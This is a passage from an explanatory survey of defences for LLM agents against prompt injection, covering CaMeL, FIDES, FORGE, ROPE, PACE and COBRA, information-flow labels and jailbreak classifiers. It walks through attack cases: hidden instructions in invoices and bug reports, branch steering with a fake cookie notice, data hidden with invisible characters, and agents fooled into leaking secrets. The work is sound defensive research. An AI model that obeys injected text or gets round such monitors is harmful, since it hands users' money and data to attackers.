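*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with checks before the program runs, describes the policies as Python functions. For the email to Bob, such a function could allow recipients the user already trusts and require approval for anyone else.

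Narisetty and colleagues list CaMeL's reported results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injection attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The loss of utility can be far larger than seven points. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two other models. CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with o4-mini-high, but only 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A likely reason is that some models are much better than others at writing a working program without seeing any of the data, as the planner must. One attack succeeded in these results, out of 144 in the banking setting with o4-mini-high.

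*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like 77% against 84% are unfair to systems of this kind. The undefended agent acts without asking, whereas real products make the user approve risky actions. A system that checks tags needs approval only for calls that break a policy, and a count of completed tasks doesn't measure the interruptions this avoids.

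But somebody has to write those policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble with such policies himself. He is still enthusiastic about CaMeL, partly because it doesn't rely on more AI to catch attacks. CaMeL could also improve privacy, because the planner never sees the user's data. The planner can therefore run in the cloud while a smaller quarantined model reads the data on the user's own machine.

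### The invoice as a program

For the request "Please pay the invoice that arrived today", a planner might write this program:

```
email = find_email("invoice received today")
bill = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number and the amount due",
    email, answer_type=Bill)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and no line of the program forwards anything. The email can't add such a line because the planner finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the email.

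A false account number can reach the payment call without an extra line, because it passes through `bill.account` just as a genuine number would. The fraudster can print it on a believable invoice, or hide an instruction that makes the quarantined model report it in place of the real one. The amount can be falsified in the same ways. A stranger can also mislead the search in the first line by sending a message that looks like today's invoice.

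Without a policy, this program pays the attacker. With one, the interpreter can use the account number's tag, which shows that the number came from an outside sender's email. A policy could block payments to any account number taken from an email but allow them if the same number came from the company's supplier database. A rule that only compares the number with a list cannot make this distinction. A new supplier is not yet in the database, so the user still has to approve the first payment.

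### Answers too small to hold an instruction

A planner that sees no outside text may lack information it needs to choose its next action. Willison allowed one exception from the start. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in the set and pass it to the planner.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included, but can't use it to make the agent send other files. This gains the attacker little, because a fake invoice would have been included anyway.

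*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general rule. Only four types of data may pass from the quarantined model to the planner: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list written by the developer. Ordinary code checks the type, so the system doesn't have to determine whether the answer is hostile. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among the hourly slots of a working week carries about six bits, both far too little to hold an instruction.

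They built three agents in an ordinary version and a version with restricted types, and attacked both.

| Agent | What the planner receives | Utility, ordinary → restricted | Attack success, ordinary → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two whole numbers for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
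| Bug fixing | The number of a file and the numbers of the faulty lines | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

The attacks were simple, fixed texts, such as a request in a bug report to create an unrelated file, so the zeros are weak experimental evidence. The case for the design depends on the argument that a number or a listed choice cannot contain a command. That argument is strongest for short answers, because a long list of whole numbers could in principle encode a sentence as character codes. A careful developer would therefore also limit the list's length and the range of its numbers.

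The bug-fixing agent's planner receives the location of the bug but not the description of what is wrong, because that description is free text. With this restriction, the agent's success rate on 247 real bug reports fell by 35.1 percentage points. The meeting scheduler lost no performance, because its planner needs only times to choose a slot. The controller can copy the meeting's description into the calendar without showing it to the planner.

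Restricting an answer's type doesn't make the answer true. The shopping agent's two numbers measure how strongly a review supports the product and how relevant it is, and an attacker who writes a review can set both to any allowed value. The agent therefore takes the median over all reviews, which works as long as attackers write fewer than half of them. Jacob and colleagues also describe a stock-trading agent that follows social media. An attacker could mislead it by posting many negative comments about a company, without any injection. An agent that reads an account number from a single invoice can't take a median, and a whole-number type allows a fraudster's account number as well as the supplier's.

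### Checking the agent's code before it runs

A programming language can place much finer restrictions on the code an agent writes. Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT around Scala 3, which has an experimental feature for tracking capabilities. A capability is a value that gives a program access to something, such as an open file or a network connection. The type of each function lists the capabilities it may use. If the agent's code uses one that the type doesn't list, the compiler rejects the code before any of it runs.

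TACIT uses this to protect secrets. It wraps a confidential document in a container called `Classified`, and the agent can process the contents only with functions that have no capabilities. Such a function can count the words in a contract but can't write to a file or send anything over the network. If the agent prints the document, the user sees the text and the agent gets only `Classified(****)`. To get a summary, the agent can pass the container to a separate trusted model, and the answer is also wrapped. The wrapping stays in place if the user asks a follow-up question.

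CaMeL tags data while a program runs, whereas TACIT checks the code before it runs. TACIT's agent also keeps the usual loop of reading results and deciding what to do next. Hostile text can therefore still influence the agent, but any code it writes has to pass the compiler.

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapping with 120 combinations of tasks and injections and 11 openly malicious requests. Neither of the two models they tried leaked a secret with the wrapping in place. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 11 of the 131 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. Sonnet resisted every injection, and both of its leaks followed requests from a user who posed as someone with authority. Its results therefore show little about how well the wrapping stops injections, but they do show that the compiler also stops a user from extracting secrets.

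On AgentDojo, TACIT and CaMeL both stop nearly all attacks. Odersky and colleagues call their utility comparable, but it depends heavily on the model. With o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse than CaMeL in all four settings, and in the office setting it completed 52.9% of tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks that CaMeL almost always failed.

Models apparently perform about as well when they write Scala as when they call tools in the usual way. In simulated customer service, three models did slightly better with Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a benchmark of software repairs, the one model tested did slightly worse, scoring 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with the usual tool calls.

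The compiler's guarantee covers only the Scala code. If the agent may start another program, only a list of allowed commands limits what that program does. The guarantee also doesn't cover correctness, so code that pays the wrong account can still compile if the agent legitimately holds a payment capability.

### Leaks through branches, refusals and timing

Private information can leak even if every tag is correct. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a private email mentions a certain project. If the email doesn't mention it, the program skips the change, and the variable keeps its old value and tag. Anyone who can read the variable can then infer that the email doesn't mention the project, although the variable's tag doesn't link it to the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) reports leaks of this kind in CaMeL. A monitor that only follows the program as it runs cannot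 catch them, because it never examines the skipped branch.

Other leaks depend on what an outsider can observe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) distinguishes attackers who see only the messages an agent sends from attackers who also see when it sends them or which requests the monitor refuses. An agent that is secure against the first kind of attacker can still leak information to the second. For example, if a monitor allows a message only when it matches text the user has approved, an attacker who sees a refusal learns that the message differed from that text. Error messages can reveal similar information.

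The CaMeL paper demonstrated such side channels, as Narisetty and colleagues note. TACIT turns errors into ordinary values, which the program can wrap like any other secret, but it does not prevent leaks through timing. A single observation may reveal only the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is usually harmless for the text of a contract but can matter a great deal if the question is whether a person has a certain illness.

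Far more can leak if a developer gives the quarantined model secrets and hostile text together. Dongol assumes that the attacker can then make the model's answer depend on anything in the prompt. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the quarantined model drafts a reply to an attacker's email and hides private data in it using invisible characters. The planner sends the draft without reading it, and a user who checks it may notice nothing. A developer can prevent this by keeping any data that the email's sender may not see out of the prompt. CaMeL can also use its tags to block such a reply, if the policy checks that the recipient may read everything that went into the draft.

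### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that never sees the data can't plan steps that depend on it. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the planner can't write the program because it can't see the list. Every design that fixes its steps in advance has this problem with context-dependent tasks, which, according to Wang and colleagues, benchmarks largely omit.

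The problem also affects tasks with no instructions in the data. An agent that answers questions from a database normally checks the results of each query and writes a better query if the results don't answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can't do this when the planner can't see the results. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the same point about software engineering, where an agent has to keep inspecting test results and revising its approach. If a CaMeL program runs into something unexpected, the quarantined model can't send the planner a description of it. Jacob and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model return an answer of a restricted type, so that the planner could at least choose between prepared alternatives.

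FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, lets the planner open a variable and read it. Once it does, according to Kolluri and colleagues, the planner's subsequent decisions count as untrusted, which restricts the actions it can take.

### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents, which look at a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. These agents seem to be the worst case for a fixed plan because they normally take a new screenshot before every action. The adaptation assumes that a planner can predict most of what may appear on the screen. The planner writes one large program with a branch for each possibility, such as a page with or without a cookie notice. A quarantined model looks at the screen, and a check reduces its report to a yes or no that selects the branch.

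These programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Any one run uses roughly half of the program. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved some smaller open models' performance by up to 19%, presumably because a stronger model did their planning.

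An attacker can't add a branch to the program but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program tells the agent to close such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tested two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, and found ways around both.

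CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click can open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces COBRA, a system that checks what the click causes. Before the agent sees any outside content, COBRA's planner sets limits on which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may submit. A proxy then compares every outgoing web request with the limits of the current branch.

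COBRA was tested on 101 tasks, written for the purpose, in which an attacker tries to steer the agent. In the cases that ordinary agents could also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with only the dual-LLM split. None succeeded against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of the utility of the dual-LLM agent, which may complete fewer tasks than an unrestricted one.

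The zero should be interpreted with care because Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits of the current branch. Harm within those limits doesn't count. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt to the plan, whereas Foerster and colleagues assume that an attacker can roughly predict it. COBRA needs an approved description of a site's operations to check the values in a request. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, which would not stop the agent from using a permitted bank's site to send money to the wrong account.

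If a task requires a critical value that neither the user nor an authorized source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it before the agent starts. For the invoice, the user would have to enter the account number or name a source the agent may trust, such as a supplier database. A hostile email then can't supply the number, but if the user copies it from the fraudster's invoice, the payment still goes to the fraudster.

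## Labels that record where data came from

CaMeL's tags are one application of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label, software updates the labels whenever it copies or combines data, and a fixed rule checks the labels against an action's requirements. The technique doesn't need a plan written in advance, so an agent can choose each step after reading earlier results, but the labels limit which steps it can take.

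### How labels combine

A label usually has two parts. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, either by marking it public or secret or by listing the people allowed to read it.

When a program derives something from two inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the mildest label that includes the restrictions of both. Joining trusted and untrusted gives untrusted. With lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose an agent summarizes two files together, one open to A, B and C and the other open to B, C and D. With ⊔ as the sign for a join and ∩ for what two lists share:

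{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The summary may go only to B and C, because it could reveal the second file to A and the first to D. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that an integrity label can also be a list, in this case of everyone who could have written the data. The join combines these lists instead of shortening them. If A, B and C can edit one file and B, C and D can edit the other, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

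Denning (1976) gave these rules a general form. Her model arranges labels in a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a join. The expression x ⊑ y means that y is at least as restrictive as x, so data with label x may flow to a place with label y. Trusted public data is at the bottom of the order and can go anywhere, while untrusted secret data is at the top. Software that enforces the rules only has to compute joins and compare labels, regardless of what the labels mean.

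In Biba's (1977) integrity model, as Narisetty and colleagues summarize it, a program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. An agent that reads a stranger's email becomes untrusted under the first rule, and the second rule then prevents it from making a payment. Both rules are needed, because the first records that the email may have influenced the agent and the second restricts what the agent can do as a result.

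Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a language model's context shaped a particular output. The cautious solution is to give every output the join of all the labels in the context. Once the context includes one untrusted web page, all the model's later decisions count as untrusted.

### The two policies in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built their agent, FIDES, around two policies:

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted context.
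- **Permitted flow.** Data may go only to people who may read it.

Kolluri and colleagues express both as limits on labels. Each tool call has a label ℓ, which comes from the context in which the model chose the call, and each argument i has its own label ℓᵢ. The tool's policy sets a limit π for the call and a limit πᵢ for each argument. The call satisfies the policy if and only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i.

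For a trusted action, the limit π is "trusted, with any confidentiality", and the same limit applies to each argument that must be trusted. For a message that sends data d to recipients R, the limit on d is "any integrity, readable by R". Adding readers to a label makes it less restrictive and so lower in the order, which means d is within the limit when every recipient is allowed to read it. The summary of the two files can go to B and C but not to A.

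Permitted flow alone limits who can receive which data, but it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message. Trusted action alone lets a user deliberately send a secret to someone new, because the decision comes from a trusted context. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues require only one of the two conditions, so a tainted agent can still write to people who are allowed to read everything in the message.

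Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report whose footer contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent can read the file because reading doesn't modify anything. But the file is private, so reading it makes the agent's context private too. The comment tool can run only in a public context, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user about it. If the instruction had been to overwrite a file, the call would have failed the integrity check instead, because the writing tool can't run in an untrusted context.

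### Hiding, inspecting and endorsing

If every tool result went straight into the planner's context, the first email would taint it and rule out most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides a result in a variable, as the dual-LLM pattern does, but only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the planner might see an email's date but get a variable name in place of its body.

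Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can also inspect a variable, which adds the variable's contents to the planner's context and taints that context. If the planner needs to know whether any recent email requests a meeting, it can limit the damage by having the quarantined model read the emails and inspecting only a yes or no answer. FIDES can record the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

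Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives utility without attacks. It shows how much utility an ordinary agent loses under the policies and how much hiding reduces that loss.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
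| FIDES with the policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, no attack actually succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's count was slightly higher, partly because it included attempts that the policies had blocked. With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding alone prevented most of them. The remaining 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting hostile text and then acting on it.

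FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks. Many travel tools are allowed to run in a tainted context as long as no private data leaks, so hiding data gained little there and made the tasks harder for the model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. In banking, much of the drop in score was intended, because many of the tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

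The labels record only where data came from, so a bad decision can satisfy every policy. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner read the trusted dates and amounts but not the hidden descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policies permitted the change because the planner's context had stayed trusted.

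If a task depends on untrusted text, the user can endorse the text so that the planner reads it as trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, its context is tainted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the planner can make all ten without asking again. That saves nine interruptions, but a single mistake can do more harm. If an attacker hid an eleventh item in the email, it would also count as trusted, whereas with separate approvals the user would have seen it as its own request.

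Declassification, the counterpart to endorsement for secrecy, means widening the list of people who may read a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of their agent because whether private information may be shared depends heavily on the situation, and they think approving individual calls handles this better than a blanket release.

### The invoice with labels

FIDES can pay the invoice with the same steps as the CaMeL program, passing the account number and the amount to the payment tool as variables. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so the call counts as trusted, but both arguments are untrusted.

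The result depends on which arguments the policy requires to be trusted. If the policy requires only the decision to pay to be trusted, FIDES allows the payment, even to a fraudster's account. If the account number must also be trusted, FIDES blocks the payment whether the number is genuine or false. Inspecting the email wouldn't help, because that would taint the context and make the call untrusted too. As with CaMeL, the agent then needs a number from a trusted database or the user's endorsement. The labels don't limit the amount, so that still requires a rule on arguments.

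Suppose the planner inspects the email, finds a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, and tries to obey. The call fails the trusted-action policy because the context is untrusted. It also fails the permitted-flow policy. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, so the fraudster may read the fraudulent email but not the user's other mail. When the agent combines the two, the join removes the fraudster from the list of permitted readers. A policy that requires only one of these conditions would let the agent send the fraudster's own words back, which does no harm.

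### A monitor outside the agent

FIDES replaces the agent's planner. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead put a monitor called FORGE around an existing agent. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One such rule is:

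`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Other rules pass these two properties along dependencies, so an action is tainted by anything tainted that it depends on, even indirectly.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4.1-mini agent that could read files at four levels of secrecy and send email. The user asked for a summary of an outside company's conflicts of interest. The company's file contained an injected instruction to email the top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The instruction was disguised as a system update and included a claim that executives had approved a compliance audit. In a second, harmless task, the agent had to summarize a quarterly report and send it to a colleague.

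They compared two FORGE policies with a prompt that warned the agent not to leak data. The first policy was the rule above, which lets the agent read anything. The second followed Bell and LaPadula's 1973 model, under which nobody may read above their clearance or send anything to people with a lower clearance. They ran the second policy twice, first with the agent cleared for top-secret files and then only for secret ones.

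With the warning prompt, the agent emailed the merger plans in all five trials, but it never did so in the five trials of each FORGE setup. The harmless task succeeded every time, with or without FORGE. The average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent kept working after FORGE refused an action.

With only five trials, a run without a leak would happen about 5% of the time even if each trial had a 45% chance of one. The blocked calls are more informative because they show that the rule held even when the injection had fooled the model. Under the rule on tainted secrets, the agent tried to email outsiders six times, and FORGE stopped every attempt. The failure of the warning is weaker evidence about warnings in general, because it involved one small model and one attack.

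### Following each argument to its source

Treating the whole context as one influence blocks many harmless actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize a web page and send the summary to Ben. The user chose Ben before the agent read the page, but the page still taints the context, so a strict policy forbids the message.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second FORGE policy that checks the origin of each destination. A tainted agent may send something only to a destination that appears in the user's request or in another trusted source, such as records the operator maintains. The user must also have asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion. If the user describes a target instead of naming it, as in "delete the largest file", FORGE finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the agent deletes that file and lists the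 folder again, another file is the largest, and this check alone would let the agent delete that one too. A further rule blocks the second deletion because a different file was the largest in an earlier listing the agent saw.

They compared the two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks in each of five rounds. In the results below, the program also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

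| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With whole-context labels | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With a check on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Checking arguments nearly doubled utility, and attacks remained rare. The whole-context policy came from FIDES, but Palumbo and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the hidden variables that FIDES uses to keep its context trusted. The comparison therefore supports using finer labels rather than coarse ones but doesn't show that FORGE is better than FIDES as a whole.

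Some attacks use only values that the policy accepts. In a few runs without the repeated request, an injection made the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates the user wanted. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue, and the policy didn't check the user's price limit.

### ROPE and PACE

Which sources an agent should trust depends on the task. The same account number might come from the request in one case and from a colleague's email in another. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, accept values from three kinds of source:

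- the user's request and the user's own identity on the platform;
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as email from a verified sender;
- the user's protected records, such as a log of completed transactions.

Before the task begins, a language model reads the request and some trusted account details, then chooses a rule for each sensitive argument that sets which sources its value may come from. The model never sees tool results, so an injection in them cannot affect its choice. As the agent works, ordinary code labels everything the agent reads with its source. When the agent calls a tool that changes something, the code checks that the value of each sensitive argument appears in full in a source its rule accepts. The rules stay fixed, but the agent can read more text from accepted sources as it works, so it can use an address it finds in one of them.

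Rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker, because the check ignores how the agent came to propose a value. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an argument protected by this check. The proof assumes that the platform verifies senders correctly and that no tool is malicious.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, attacks on agents using ROPE succeeded between 0.2% and 0.3% of the time across four models, and the agents kept up to 84% of their undefended utility. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defense, 36.7% with ROPE, and 6.7% with Progent. With no defense, 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. Progent did much better on AgentDojo, which suggests that rules derived from the request work poorly when the task depends on what the agent finds.

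The request to pay the invoice, "the one that arrived today", doesn't name a sender, so ROPE could take the account number only from the request itself or from protected records, such as an earlier payment to the same supplier. If the user had asked the agent to pay Alice's invoice, ROPE could also accept a number from an email that the mail system attributes to Alice. This check would stop a stranger posing as Alice, but not a criminal who had taken over her mailbox.

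FIDES and ROPE both assume that the descriptions of the agent's tools are trustworthy. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because agents increasingly install tools and written instructions from strangers. It describes an add-on that sends email and has a harmless and a malicious version with the same code. The harmless version's written instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the malicious version's tell it to include a password. Inspecting the code before installation therefore cannot distinguish them.

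PACE therefore checks each call in two ways just before it runs. The first check uses a graph of data sources to determine whether untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe effect through the call. If so, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to break the connection, which usually means blocking the call. The second check compares the call's effects with the permissions in the user's authenticated request, including its purpose, resources and budget. Model-generated text cannot add permissions.

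In tests on eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced utility by at most three percentage points. In a limited search for attacks that adapt to the defence, none of the 30 attempts worked. When Li and colleagues switched off parts of the system, they found that most of the security came from the permission check, so the graph of data sources contributed less than the system's name suggests. The version they tested can also restore a call that the graph check blocked, and it can alter a call without checking it again. Their proof that the graph check breaks unsafe connections applies to a stricter version, which they did not test.

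### Influence that a monitor cannot see

A monitor outside the model can observe the model's inputs and outputs. Narisetty and colleagues point out that it cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into a tool-call argument. For example, if an agent reads a user's request and ten web pages and then writes an email, nothing in the email reliably indicates which page influenced which sentence.

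FIDES and the basic FORGE policies assume that everything in the context influenced the model's output, which is safe but restrictive. ROPE and the finer FORGE policy instead check whether an argument's value appears in a trusted source. This works well for account numbers and email addresses, which a model has to copy exactly, but it is of little use for free text. PACE also searches arguments for protected data and recognizes it in several encodings, but it misses secrets that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

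Matching values also doesn't show why the agent chose one trusted value over another. If a rule accepts any account number from the user's records, an injection could still make the agent pay the wrong supplier. The attacker would have to gain from a payment to someone the user already deals with, which rules out most fraud but not all.

Costa and colleagues mention a third approach, in which software searches for a smaller part of the context that yields a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from that part alone. The new answer takes only the labels of the text that went into it. A planner can also avoid some taint by reading less. In one Slack task, FIDES's planner fetched the list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the unnecessary call made its context untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues tell their agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan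 around such problems.

### When the first label is wrong

Joins carry labels forward correctly, but they cannot correct a label that was wrong at the start. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This let them test the policies with accurate labels, but only because they knew where the attacks were. A developer who labels a real company's mail, files and databases has no such list, so the absence of successful attacks in these tests does not show how well developers would choose labels. A label's list of permitted readers can also be wrong, because an email's addresses show who received it but not who may read it after someone has shared it more widely.

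In Microsoft's framework, data from a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. If the developer of the GitHub agent forgot to label the tool that reads bug reports, an instruction in a report could make the agent overwrite a file, because the context would still count as trusted. If the developer forgot to label the tool that reads files, the agent could post the secrets. Microsoft is considering making unlabelled data untrusted. A forgotten label would then cause a blocked action, which someone would notice, whereas now it can go unnoticed. But more contexts would become untrusted, and they would stay that way for the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removed the untrusted text.

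An agent can also create false labels by saving data. For example, if it copies an account number from an email into the address book, a later task that treats the address book as a trusted record will trust the number, even though no one endorsed it. ROPE prevents this by requiring every value written into a protected record to come from the platform or to have passed the check on its origin.

Hostile text that a user pastes into a request also gets a false label, for the same reason that it defeats the dual-LLM pattern. An interface could let users mark pasted text as untrusted, but the label would be correct only if they did so.

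Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose cryptographic signatures to make labels harder to forge. Each prompt carries a signature, a policy and a link to the prompt it came from, back to the user's original request. When an agent derives a new prompt, the new policy is the overlap of the old one with the policies of the tool and the organization:

new policy = old policy ∩ tool policy ∩ organization's policy

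A derived prompt can therefore lose permissions but never gain them. If the user's request to analyse sales figures excludes access to passwords, no step the agent derives from it can access them, regardless of any justification in a document. The system also protects the agent's stored history with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. Inserting a false entry or changing an old one breaks the chain.

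These measures protect a label after someone assigns it, including when agents pass work to each other, but they don't establish that the label was right. For example, if an agent fetches a hostile web page with permission, the page enters the history as a genuine result and the chain remains intact.

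## Learned monitors that judge text and actions

Rules and labels can establish where an account number came from, but not whether an email is a fraud or whether the user would want a payment that every policy permits. A learned monitor estimates such things from training examples or written instructions. It can catch a dangerous action that nobody thought to forbid, but it can also misjudge an ordinary one.

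### Examples, scores and thresholds

Developers train a monitor on examples of what it should flag and what it should let pass. Real examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce, so developers often generate synthetic ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden.

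The researchers began with a set of written rules, which they call a constitution. It lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests on these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers. Software made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. The researchers trained the monitors on all of these examples and a large stock of harmless text. If the policy changes, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

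The trained monitor gives each input a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmless and dangerous inputs usually overlap, so no threshold avoids every error. A lower threshold catches more dangerous inputs but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the system could refuse at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in a public collection of real chats.

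A developer can also use an ordinary language model as a monitor by giving it written instructions instead of training it. If the model answers only yes or no, it produces no score to compare with a threshold, so the developer adjusts how strict it is by changing the instructions, for example by telling it to block when in doubt.

### What the monitor reads

Monitors for language models differ mainly in what they take as input.

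| Monitor | What it reads | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of injected text | Web pages, files and other tool results | Whether the text tries to hijack the agent |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers as it runs | Whatever its training examples were labelled for |
| Conversation classifier | The user's requests and the model's answers | Whether the content is forbidden |
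| Judge of actions | Proposed tool calls, usually with the user's request | Whether the action is dangerous or unauthorized |

A monitor trained on one kind of input may work badly on another. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that includes a detector trained on the text of prompt injections. In a test on 50 legitimate actions by the agent itself, such as writing a file or sending an email, the detector wrongly blocked 14, each with a confidence of 1.00. High confidence is therefore little evidence that a detector is right when the input is unlike its training examples.

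In the system's default setup, the actions that confused the detector go to a different evaluator, and the system blocked none of the 50. With so few actions, the false positive rate could still be several percent.

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because it needs access to the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. The other monitors can be separate models from another company.

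### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built two conversation classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checked the user's prompt. The other scored the answer after every token and stopped it as soon as the score passed a set threshold. They mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions in a field and so could help a non-expert through a long process.

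About 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that achieved this for all ten. One had seemed to, but only because a programming error in the ordinary code around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

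This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues built a practical version with smaller models, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that in automated tests it reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

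The system that faced 3,000 hours of attacks was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate, and a practical monitor had not yet withstood the human attackers. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

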